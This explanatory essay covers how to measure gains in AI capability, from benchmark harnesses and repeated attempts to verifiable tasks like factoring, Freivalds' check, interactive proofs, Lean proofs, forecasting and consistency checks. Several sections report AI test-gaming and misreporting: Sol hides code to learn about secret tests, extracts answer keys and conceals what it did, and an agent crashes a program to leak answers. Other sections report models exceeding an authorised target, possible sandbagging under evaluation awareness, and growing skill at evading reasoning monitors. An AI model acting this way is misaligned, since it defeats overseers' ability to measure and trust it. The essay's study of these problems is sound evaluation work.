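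If the number of attempts is known, the success rate per attempt can be estimated. The software developer Simon Willison notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on a test of reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without its source code. If all the items were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a 70% chance of success on each attempt would produce that score. The 99.2% isn't misleading, since it is reported with the number of attempts, but comparing it with another model's score on a single attempt would be unfair.

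Extra attempts are a legitimate part of a system's ability if the system chooses its final answer without seeing the answer key. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the "refinement loop" as the defining theme of that year's competition. In this loop, a system repeatedly revises its solution to a task in response to a feedback signal. If the same feedback would be available in real use, the improvement is real, although a fair comparison would give the old version as many revisions. If the best attempt is chosen using the answer key, the score includes help that no user would have.

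A company can choose which tests to report, as well as which runs. Suppose it tries an unimproved system on 20 independent benchmarks, and luck alone has a 5% chance of producing a convincing gain on each. It then has a 64% chance of getting at least one convincing gain to announce.

A single agent's results can vary a lot from run to run. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* also describes the Meta-Agent Challenge, in which frontier systems had a day to build a working agent from scratch. Only five of 39 configurations beat a simple agent that a human engineer had built, and the same prompt could produce a working agent on one run and a broken one on the next. Anyone who saw only the successful runs would overestimate these systems.

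### The GPT-5.6 Sol result

A system can also get a high score by cheating on the test. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

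The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these runs.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

The way a tester counts cheating can greatly change a system's score. Suppose a system attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails two honestly and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the tester leaves those five tasks out. The 30% may be too low, because the system might have solved some of the five honestly if it had not found a shortcut. The 80% includes credit for work the system didn't do. The 60% is based on only five tasks, which may be unusually easy, so that the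 system had little reason to cheat, or unusually secure, so that it couldn't.

METR considers none of its three figures a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative about a model this able. The 270-hour figure is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The 11.3-hour figure isn't a safe lower limit, because any cheating METR missed was counted as honest success. METR adds that its prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

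The choice of rule would change the ranking of models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* places Sol, at 11.3 hours, roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of both.

METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That reasoning is sensible for an ordinary new release, but it would help the engineer much less, because she has to check a claim that her system has broken with the trend and can't assume that the developer's scores are right.

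### Why a weaker tester misses more cheating

METR's staff could recognise what Sol had done because they understand software well, but a weaker tester might miss it. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, one agent deliberately wrote a program that would crash and reveal the answer key in its error messages. A tester who can't follow the code would see a program that crashed, and then a better program. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that studies of such cases consistently find that stronger models do this more often and more subtly.

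Having another model read the transcripts helps, but a weak reviewer has the same problem. In METR's experiments, one model reviewed an agent's actions and had to judge whether the agent was pursuing a second, hidden task. The reviewer's accuracy depended on how strong it was relative to the agent. A tester whose only trusted reviewer is last year's model should therefore expect it to miss more of what this year's model does.

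Transcripts can be incomplete or false. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that Sol tried to hide what it had done. METR argued in October 2026 that companies should protect the tools they use to observe AI systems as carefully as any other security-critical infrastructure. Later that month it reported that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found new vulnerabilities. At a minimum, the engineer should store the transcripts where the system can't change them.

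Some checks work even if the tester wouldn't recognise the exploit. She can grade the same answers with a second scoring program, written separately and kept on another machine. If a system's code passes 95% of the tests in the first program and 40% in the second, something is wrong with the first result, even if she can't find out what. She can also include a few tasks that have no honest solution, such as writing a program that satisfies two contradictory requirements, so that any success on them is false.

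OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a related test of what a model does when its task is difficult or impossible. Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra never did. Astra may have scored 0% because it is much better behaved or because it is better at telling when it is being tested.

### Two scores for one model

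In September 2026, ARC Prize published two very different scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that systems must learn by playing. Nobody accused Astra of cheating. ARC Prize had run the same model on the same games, but in two different harnesses.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and a process called compaction condenses the conversation when it gets too long. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, at about $19,000.

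The two best scores come from different reasoning settings, but a large gap remains when the settings match. At the highest setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. With reasoning switched off, it scored 35.2% and 96.7%. Results with the Standard harness were also erratic, falling to 17.5% when Astra reasoned a little.

The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because every model gets the same simple interface, but the 99.9% score is the better estimate of what Astra can do for a customer who uses it as OpenAI intends. OpenAI had complained in July that the official harness discarded its models' reasoning after every move, so they had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI turned on the two features it uses in its own products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI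 benefits from the change, but its complaint is fair, because a test that erases a model's memory partly measures how well the model takes notes.

To measure a gain, the tester has to use the same harness for both versions. Many reports, including one by the news site TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. A later TNW article, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, points out that the two scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is 55 points instead of 92 but still a very large gain. Judging by Sol's 38.3% on the public games, Astra would also be far ahead with memory turned on for both models, so the improvement doesn't depend on the choice of harness, although its size does.

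When the models are closer in ability, the harness can matter more than the model. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 88.0 on a test of command-line work and Sol scored 88.8. Sol scored 91.9 in a mode that divides the work among several subagents. Someone who compared the 91.9 with the 88.0 would credit the new model with a gain of 3.9 points, although about four fifths of it came from the subagents.

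Some harness gains are real, however. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that Poetiq, a company that builds harnesses automatically, raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on a programming benchmark from 78.6% to 90.9% without changing the model. Users of the whole system would get that improvement. If the engineer's system revised its own harness, the revised harness is part of what she is testing, and she should hold everything else fixed. She could then run the old model with the revised harness to see how much of the gain the harness produces alone.

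### When a low score hides ability

Sol's 7.8% was low partly because of the harness. A system can also score below its ability by refusing to answer, or by recognising the test and holding back.

Refusals are the easier problem because the tester can see them. Developers train models to refuse some dangerous requests, and tests of dangerous knowledge contain many such requests. The LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra* quotes OpenAI's solution of counting refusals as successes and treating the result as an upper bound. If a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and refuses 20, its score without refusals would be between 50% and 70%.

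But this rule can create a false gain. If the old version answers 50 correctly and refuses five, its upper bound is 55%. If the new version also answers 50 correctly but refuses 25, its upper bound rises to 75% only because it refuses more often. According to the LessWrong post, several of Astra's largest jumps in biology may have come about this way. Publishing the number of refusals next to the score would let readers check for this.

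Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect. It becomes possible when a system has evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises or suspects it is being tested, because a system that can tell a test from real work could behave differently in the two. Evaluation awareness needn't lower the score, and people who know they are taking an exam usually try harder.

Evidence that models recognise tests has grown. When evaluating Sol, METR saw the model do substantial reasoning about the test environment. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests of Astra show. In November, thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quoted OpenAI's finding that the next version of Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than the first.

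It is much less certain whether any of these models held back. On OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor at the "High" level and slightly better at the more demanding "Critical" level. Among outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found a mix of improvements and declines. The blogger thezvi thinks the best explanation is that the model detected that it was being tested and was less inclined to do well. That is possible, but the evaluators used different tests, and a model that had improved at only some biology tasks would produce similar disagreements.

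Reading the model's reasoning is the most direct check. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how an AI reviewer of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR decide that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a list of questions about whether the reasoning and test results could be misleading. This check may be becoming less useful. OpenAI reports that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, and that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. METR wrote in its evaluation of Sol that it might become more worried if future models showed less bad behaviour, because they may have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ruling this out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

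A tester without that access can compare test results with how the system does in ordinary work, and look for odd patterns, such as failing easy items while solving harder ones of the same kind. Otherwise she should treat a score as a minimum, which means that the difference between two scores may overstate the real gain. If the old version scored 40% and the new one scored 70%, but the old one was capable of 65%, the real gain is at most five points unless the new version also scored below its ability.

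### A checklist for the engineer

Outside testers often have little time. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release and used five tasks. The engineer should therefore complete the first four steps before she runs either version.

1. Prepare private items. Keep them on a machine that the system can't reach, and add some published items of the same kind for comparison. If the test sends the items to the developer's servers, assume that the developer now has them and write new ones for the next test.
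2. Freeze the harness and the computing budget. Record the tools, memory settings, reasoning level and spending limit, and use them for both versions. If the developer says that the harness is unfair, run both versions again in the developer's harness and publish all four scores.
3. Declare the number of runs per item and how to combine them. Publish every run, including the ones that crashed, and don't add runs after seeing the results.
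4. Write down the scoring rules for cheating and refusals. One reasonable rule is to count cheating as failure, and also to publish the score with cheating counted as success. If the new version is ahead under one rule and behind under the other, the test hasn't settled whether it improved.
5. Review the transcripts, using the strongest trustworthy reviewer available and hiding which version produced each one. Read every run on the items that decide the result, and a random sample of the others. If 60 random transcripts contain no cheating that the reviewer can recognise, the rate of such cheating is probably below 5%. The rate of cheating that the reviewer can't recognise could still be anything.

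## Using tasks that are hard to solve and easy to check

The engineer's checklist protects her test from false scores, but she still needs items that are too hard for her to solve. She can set such items if, as with her sudoku, confirming an answer takes far less ability or work than finding one. For some other tasks, computer scientists have devised checks that stay reliable no matter how much more capable the system is than the person checking.

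### Starting from the answer

The simplest method is to choose the answer first and build the question around it. The engineer picks two large prime numbers, multiplies them, and asks the system which primes she used. Her computer multiplies them instantly, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. In 2020 researchers factored a 250-digit number of this kind, using the equivalent of about 2,700 years on one processor core. The engineer can make her questions harder by adding digits, and she doesn't need an expert to write the answer key.

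She also has to find the primes. Pierre de Fermat discovered that if p is prime and a is not a multiple of p, then a raised to the power p − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. For p = 221 and a = 24, the remainder is 81, so 221 can't be prime. The test proves this without finding the factors, 13 and 17. Some values, such as a = 38, leave a remainder of 1 even though 221 isn't prime, so she should try several. Standard software uses a refined version of this test and finds a 150-digit prime in seconds.

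She can build other puzzles in the same way. For example, she could take a finished school timetable, write down rules it satisfies, and ask for any timetable that satisfies them all. Or she could introduce a bug into a working program and ask the system to fix it.

A problem that looks hard may have a shortcut. Suppose a tester multiplies 83 by 97 and asks for the factors of 8,051. The square root of 8,051 is just under 90, and 90² − 8,051 is 49, or 7². So 8,051 is 90² − 7², which factors into (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). This trick works just as quickly on a 300-digit number if its two primes are very close together, so a system that factored such a number might only have used this old trick. Choosing the primes independently at random defeats this shortcut, but there could be others, because nobody has proved that factoring is hard.

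The system could also run a published factoring program, in which case the result would depend mostly on its hardware. The engineer could rule this out by using a number too long for any known program. But then she would learn nothing from a failure, because everyone else would fail too.

### Checking a result without repeating the work

The tester can sometimes check an answer that she didn't choose in advance. In 1989 the computer scientists Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed checking programs one output at a time instead of proving that they work on every input. Their checker gets a program and one of its answers, and can run the program on other inputs. It should almost always accept the answer if the program is always right, and almost always reject the answer if it is wrong. They also required the checker to take much less time than solving the problem, so it can't just redo the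 work. This suits the engineer, who doesn't understand the revised code but can run it.

The standard example is older than their definition. Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, found a way to check the product of two matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose the system claims that C is the product of A and B, where

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

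The 51 in C should be 50. To check C, the tester picks a random column r of zeros and ones. She multiplies B by r, then multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is correct, the two always match. With r = (0, 1), she gets (22, 50) from A and B but (22, 51) from C, so she finds the error. With r = (1, 0), both give (19, 43) and she misses it. She would catch the mistake with two of the four possible columns.

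The tester catches a wrong product at least half the time, whatever the error is. Suppose an entry in column j of C is wrong. If she switches entry j of r from 0 to 1 and leaves the rest of r alone, the mismatch in the row containing that entry changes by the size of the error. The mismatch can't be zero both times, so at least one of the two choices of r exposes the error.

For 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, computing the product again in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. Each check multiplies a matrix by a column three times, which takes 3 million multiplications, so twenty checks take about 60 million. A wrong product passes all twenty less than once in a million times. If she instead draws the entries of r from 0 to 999,999, at most one of the million values for entry j can let a wrong product pass, so a single check is about as safe as those twenty.

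This guarantee holds even if the answer came from a system vastly more able than the tester, provided that the system can't predict r. If it knew that r would be (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column of C without being caught. The tester should therefore draw r after she receives the answer, on a machine the system can't reach.

### Interactive proofs

A tester can ask several questions to check claims that no single answer would settle. In an interactive proof, a verifier of limited ability asks random questions of a prover of any ability, who tries to convince the verifier that a claim is true.

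Suppose the system claims that two road maps with 500 unnamed towns each are different, meaning that no relabelling of the towns turns one map into the other. The engineer can't try every relabelling, so she secretly flips a coin to choose a map, shuffles its towns, and asks the system which map she started from. A capable enough system can always tell if the maps are different, but if they are the same map drawn twice, the shuffled copy gives no information about the coin flip, and no system, however powerful, can do better than guess. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

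A similar method lets her check a sum that is too long to add up. For example, adding the values of g(x, y) = 2x + xy for every combination of x and y, where each is 0 or 1, gives 0 + 0 + 2 + 3 = 5. A dishonest system claims that the total is 6.

1. The engineer asks for a formula in x alone, with the values for y = 0 and y = 1 already added together. The true one is 5x. But her first check is that the values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to the claimed total, and 5x gives only 5. The system has to send a false formula, such as 1 + 4x, which gives 6.
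2. She picks a random x, say 7. The false formula gives 29, although g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) is really 35. The system now has to defend a false claim about a shorter sum.
3. She asks for a formula in y with x fixed at 7. The true one is 14 + 7y, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 35, so the system sends 8 + 13y, which gives 29. She picks a random y, say 3. The system's formula gives 47, and she can work out for herself that g(7, 3) is 35.

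Two different straight lines meet at most once, so if she picks from a million values, each false formula has at most a one-in-a-million chance of matching the true one at the value she picks. Adding the four terms directly would have been easier, but a sum over 100 such variables has about 10³⁰ terms, and she would need only 100 rounds to check it.

Adi Shamir used this method in 1990 to prove the theorem IP = PSPACE, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. IP is the set of yes-or-no questions on which a prover can convince a verifier whose working time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the set of yes-or-no questions that a computer could settle with the same kind of limit on its memory but no limit on its time. One example is whether the first player can force a win from a given position in Hex, on a board of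 any size. Because the two sets are the same, a verifier who can't analyse the position could still become almost certain of the answer with a prover's help.

Real AI systems don't meet some of the theorem's assumptions. It covers claims with an exact mathematical form, which "this business plan will work" doesn't have. It also assumes the prover has unlimited computing power. An honest system may have to add up those 10³⁰ terms itself to supply the true formula in the first round, and if it can't, it may be unable to prove a correct claim. The verifier also has to follow the procedure without mistakes and keep her random choices unpredictable. Debate between AI systems borrows from this theory but asks a person to judge much less exact claims.

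### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematicians can check more kinds of claim with Lean, a programming language for proofs. A proof in Lean spells out how each step follows from definitions, accepted axioms or earlier results. A small program called the kernel then checks every step. If the kernel accepts the file, and the file has no gaps or extra assumptions, the statement in it is proved. The tester doesn't need to understand the proof or trust its author, but she does have to trust the kernel. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says that Lean surely has bugs but that false acceptances should be exceedingly rare.

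A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what she meant. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Suppose a tester writes that (n − 1) + 1 = n for every natural number n. This looks true, but a system could correctly disprove it with n = 0, because Lean evaluates (0 − 1) + 1 as 1. The disproof would only show that her statement didn't match the ordinary arithmetic she had in mind. Checking the statement takes mathematical knowledge, but usually far less than checking the proof, because the statement may be a few lines long and the proof thousands.

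She also has to stop the system from changing the statement. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, list ways to cheat, such as proving a similar-looking theorem, redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or adding the conclusion as an axiom. They use a program called Comparator, which keeps its own copy of the statement, rejects any proof of a different statement, and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel.

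A test that requires proofs in Lean can also be harder than the mathematics itself, so a system could solve a problem and still fail. When an OpenAI model settled the unit distance problem, a well-known question in geometry, its written proof was 18 pages long. The later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mostly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet added to Lean's library.

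Conversely, a system can pass even though its written proof is wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the original equals 1 and the factored form equals −1. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, Astra found the right factors and produced a valid proof. Lean was correct to accept it, but theaccepted proof was Astra's own argument and not the one it had been given.

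Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the written paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that an unreleased model had shown that solutions to these equations can break down in finite time. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest result in the Lean code requires five and is therefore weaker. The researchers claim only that the Lean code doesn't show the paper is right, not that the paper is wrong.

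How much this matters depends on the claim. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI accepts its models may have found two different proofs. If the engineer only wants to know whether a system can solve the problem, a valid Lean proof is enough. If she wants to learn from the written paper or judge how well the system explains its reasoning, somebody still has to read the paper.

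### Sixty-eight open problems

A tester with a proof checker can set problems that nobody has solved. Adamczewski and Bloom did this with questions posed or popularised by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. In August 2026 Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these questions, chose 68 conjectures that were still open. He thought each would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it. A system scores by proving or disproving a conjecture in Lean.

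AI companies tend to announce their successes and may not disclose what they spent or how much their mathematicians helped. In this test, each model gets one attempt at every problem, with a $300 budget, a 72-hour limit, no internet access and no human help. The problems are open, so the model can't have memorised a published solution.

The tester still has to confirm that a problem is open. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports an OpenAI manager's announcement that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, replied that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, which is useful but is a different ability from solving an open problem.

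Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, for $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra's prices weren't public yet, so the software calculated its costs using Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore threw out a third solution, which had actually cost $405 and was over budget.

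Astra's two solutions to Sol's none are only weak evidence that Astra is better. Even with a 50% chance of solving each problem, Sol would fail both a quarter of the time. But further attempts suggest that Astra's results weren't luck. It solved one of the two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four, and some of the repeated solutions used different arguments. With larger budgets, it solved three more problems at least once, though two of them in only one of three attempts. Repeated attempts are needed to show how reliably a system solves an open problem.

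The failures are harder to interpret. Across 172 completed attempts at 56 of the other problems, Astra solved none. The benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in a release by OpenAI. Others had therefore solved at least 12 of the problems that Astra failed to solve, so its failures did not show that all 56 were too hard for every current system. The 51 unsolved problems may be just beyond today's systems or far beyond them, and a few might be impossible to settle from Lean's axioms.

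The score also depends on how the problems relate to one another. Three of the 68 conjectures concern the number of colours needed to paint a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians know the answer is 5, 6 or 7, and each value is a separate conjecture, so proving one would settle all three. Seven other conjectures concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, and one new idea might help with several of these.

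### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI released solutions to many of the Erdős problems on 6 October 2026. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems to an internal model and published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

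OpenAI improved on earlier announcements by giving the number of problems attempted. That number suggests that the model produced a publishable result for about one problem in ten. This is only a rough guide, because a family can cover more than one problem, some results are partial, and OpenAI chose which ones were significant enough to publish. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* adds that the company didn't publish its prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance they contained.

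Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of publishing them. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, the cause was a sign error, and OpenAI also revised 14 other papers. It found these faults in an internal audit. The 17 papers are about 2% of the total, but this isn't an estimate of the error rate, since hardly anyone had read the rest. A company representative said that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification.

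The evidence is much stronger for the results with Lean proofs. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is extremely hard to improve even slightly on the approximation a standard method gives. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) was fairly sure that the proof was correct because it came with a Lean certificate, although almost no human had yet understood any of the released proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards proving the conjecture for years, told him that the paper read "like something written by someone who’s on psychedelics". An expert who can't follow the paper can still compare the Lean statement with the conjecture and use Lean's kernel to check the proof.

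If a result has no Lean proof, the tester again needs experts to check it. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who looked up one of his favourite problems and found the paper unintelligible. The writer also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results, which it called a serious hallucination. Sol is weaker than the model that wrote the paper, so the result may be wrong, or Sol may have failed to follow the argument.

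Outsiders had confirmed little by the end of October. OpenAI announced three more results that month. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that one is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast any program can solve certain logic puzzles. It comes with a Lean proof, and a group that includes two of the people who proposed the hypothesis is due to review it. If it holds up, some puzzles are easier in principle than most experts thought, though not necessarily easy in practice. A tester who relies on a problem being hard is usually relying on a belief like this hypothesis.

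The third result concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Until someone outside the company can check the proof, the engineer has only OpenAI's word for it and can't count it towards a claim of greater ability.

### Forecasts and laboratory results

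The tester can check some tasks by waiting. She asks both versions of the system for the probabilities of future events, such as a bill passing by March or a company's sales rising. The answers can't leak because they don't exist yet. When the dates have passed, she compares the two versions' Brier scores, as she could for the system's predictions about its own answers. She doesn't need to know any politics or economics to do this.

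But a forecasting test needs many questions, because even a good forecaster is often wrong. Suppose every event on her list has a 70% chance of happening, and the old version forecasts 50% for each while the new one forecasts 70%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.21, and she needs about 84 independent questions before this gap is twice its standard error. If the old version had forecast 65%, the gap would be 0.0025 and she would need more than 1,300. She can therefore detect a large gain within a few months but will probably miss a small one.

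The questions also have to be independent. If 40 of the 84 depend on who wins the same election, one lucky guess could decide the result. She should write the questions herself, so that the system can't choose easy ones, and leave out events that the system or its developer could influence. She should also test both versions on the same day with the same access to news. Otherwise the new version may seem wiser only because it had later news.

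Laboratory experiments work in a similar way. The engineer could ask the old and new versions for ten molecules each that should block a certain enzyme, and add ten random molecules from the same catalogue. A technician then tests all thirty without knowing who chose which. If about one in ten random molecules works, a version that chose no better than chance would get five or more right only about once in 600 tries. The technician doesn't need to understand how either version chose, though the tests could be slow and expensive. The results also wouldn't show whether the system understood the chemistry or had read about similar molecules.

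### The tasks that are missing

Tasks that are easy to check are a biased sample of intelligent work. Even within mathematics, many tests of open problems accept only an answer that a program can check directly, such as a particular graph or formula. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that most open problems ask for a general proof. Lean makes many more of these problems testable, but only those that someone can state in Lean. Tests that use Lean also measure whether a system can solve problems, but not whether it can find good ones. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who writes that in his own work, discovering the right statements is often much harder than proving them.

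The bias may also exaggerate the gain. Developers can train a system on a task by letting it try many times and rewarding the right answers, which is easiest when a program can check the answers. For this reason, the essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* argues that AI will improve most readily on tasks that are easy to verify. If so, the engineer is testing her system on the kinds of tasks where gains are likely to be largest. It could become much better at proofs and programming puzzles while hardly improving at writing a fair performance review.

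Easy checks are still useful. If a system solves problems that defeated every mathematician who tried them, and an independent checker accepts the proofs, then its ability in that area is real, even if the tester can't follow its reasoning. But she would need other evidence to conclude the same about tasks she can't check so easily.

A tester can pay experts to grade a small sample. First Proof, a challenge built on research problems that its setters had solved but not published, shows how much work this takes. The setters' own solutions were available, but OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In the second round, the organisers used a pool of thirty referees to grade 39 proofs from four AI systems, with two or three referees reading each proof. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade.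 The referees could also judge whether a proof was new and well explained, which Lean can't do, but the organisers would have to repeat all of the grading for the next system.

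## Judging answers when there is no reliable key

First Proof's referees could grade the proofs because mathematicians largely agree on what makes a proof correct. Company directors don't agree as much about strategy, and neither do scientists about which question to study next. If the engineer's system claims to have become better at this kind of work, she has no answer key, and she may not get one by waiting. When a court keeps a suspect in jail, for example, nobody finds out whether he would have committed a crime if released.

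### Two answers that can't both be right

If a system gives a company a 30% chance of going bankrupt by 2028 and a 20% chance by 2030, at least one figure is wrong, because a company that fails by 2028 has also failed by 2030. The tester can see this without knowing anything about the company. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turns this idea into a method. The tester picks a rule that the true answers must obey, writes groups of questions it applies to, asks each question separately, and counts the groups in which the answers break the rule.

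The number of conflicting pairs gives a minimum error rate. If the answers conflict in 100 of 1,000 separate pairs, at least 100 of the 2,000 answers (5%) are wrong, though the tester doesn't learn which ones.

Fluri and colleagues first tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. Leela rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If the board has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring it changes nothing about the game, so the rating should stay the same. In 200,000 such positions, the rating changed by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Swapping the two players' pieces in 400,000 positions from a database of games changed the rating by more than 0.1 in only 0.07% of cases. In one master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, but after that move,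 which gave White an opportunity for checkmate, it put Black's chance at 0%.

Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the conflicts by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Random sampling also missed many of them. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many with a program that evolved positions to provoke conflicts. Leela beats everyone despite these errors, so a tester who finds a conflict has caught a bad decision but hasn't disproved a claim about the system's level.

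Language models did much worse when asked to forecast. The table shows the share of question groups with a strong violation (above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1).

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Running totals never fall, and record times never rise | 42.0% | 16.0% |
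| Forecasts for two related events obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Random variation explains little of this. When the researchers asked the same question four times verbatim, they got less than a fifth as many strong violations as when they reworded it.

The last row looks worse than it is because its scoring is stricter. Bayes' rule gives two ways to calculate the chance that both events happen, and the researchers take the square root of the difference between the two results. A difference of four percentage points is therefore enough for a strong violation, while the probabilities of an event and its opposite have to add up to 20 points more or less than 100%.

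*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) puts all the checks on one scale by treating forecasts as prices in a betting market. The measure is the profit that a trader could guarantee by exploiting the conflict, whatever happens. If a system gives an event a chance a and its opposite a chance b, the profit works out as

$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{(1-a)\,b}\right)$$

The measure is zero when a and b add up to 1, and a system fails the check at 0.01 or more. Forecasts of 60% and 50% give 0.010, just enough to fail. Forecasts of 2% and 93% give 0.016, even though their sum is only five points from 100%, because the measure penalizes inconsistency more heavily when forecasts are near-certain.

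The rates in the table come from 2023 models. A current system would probably do better on the first three rules, on which GPT-4 had already improved a lot. But *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports even the simplest kind of conflict in a newer model. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, reversed 8% of its verdicts on which of two answers was better when it judged the same pair again.

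In the legal test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects with real criminal records, and to invented versions of the same suspects with better or worse records. In 78 cases (5%), it denied bail to the original suspect but granted it to a version with a worse record. A model that denied bail to everyone would have produced no such conflicts.

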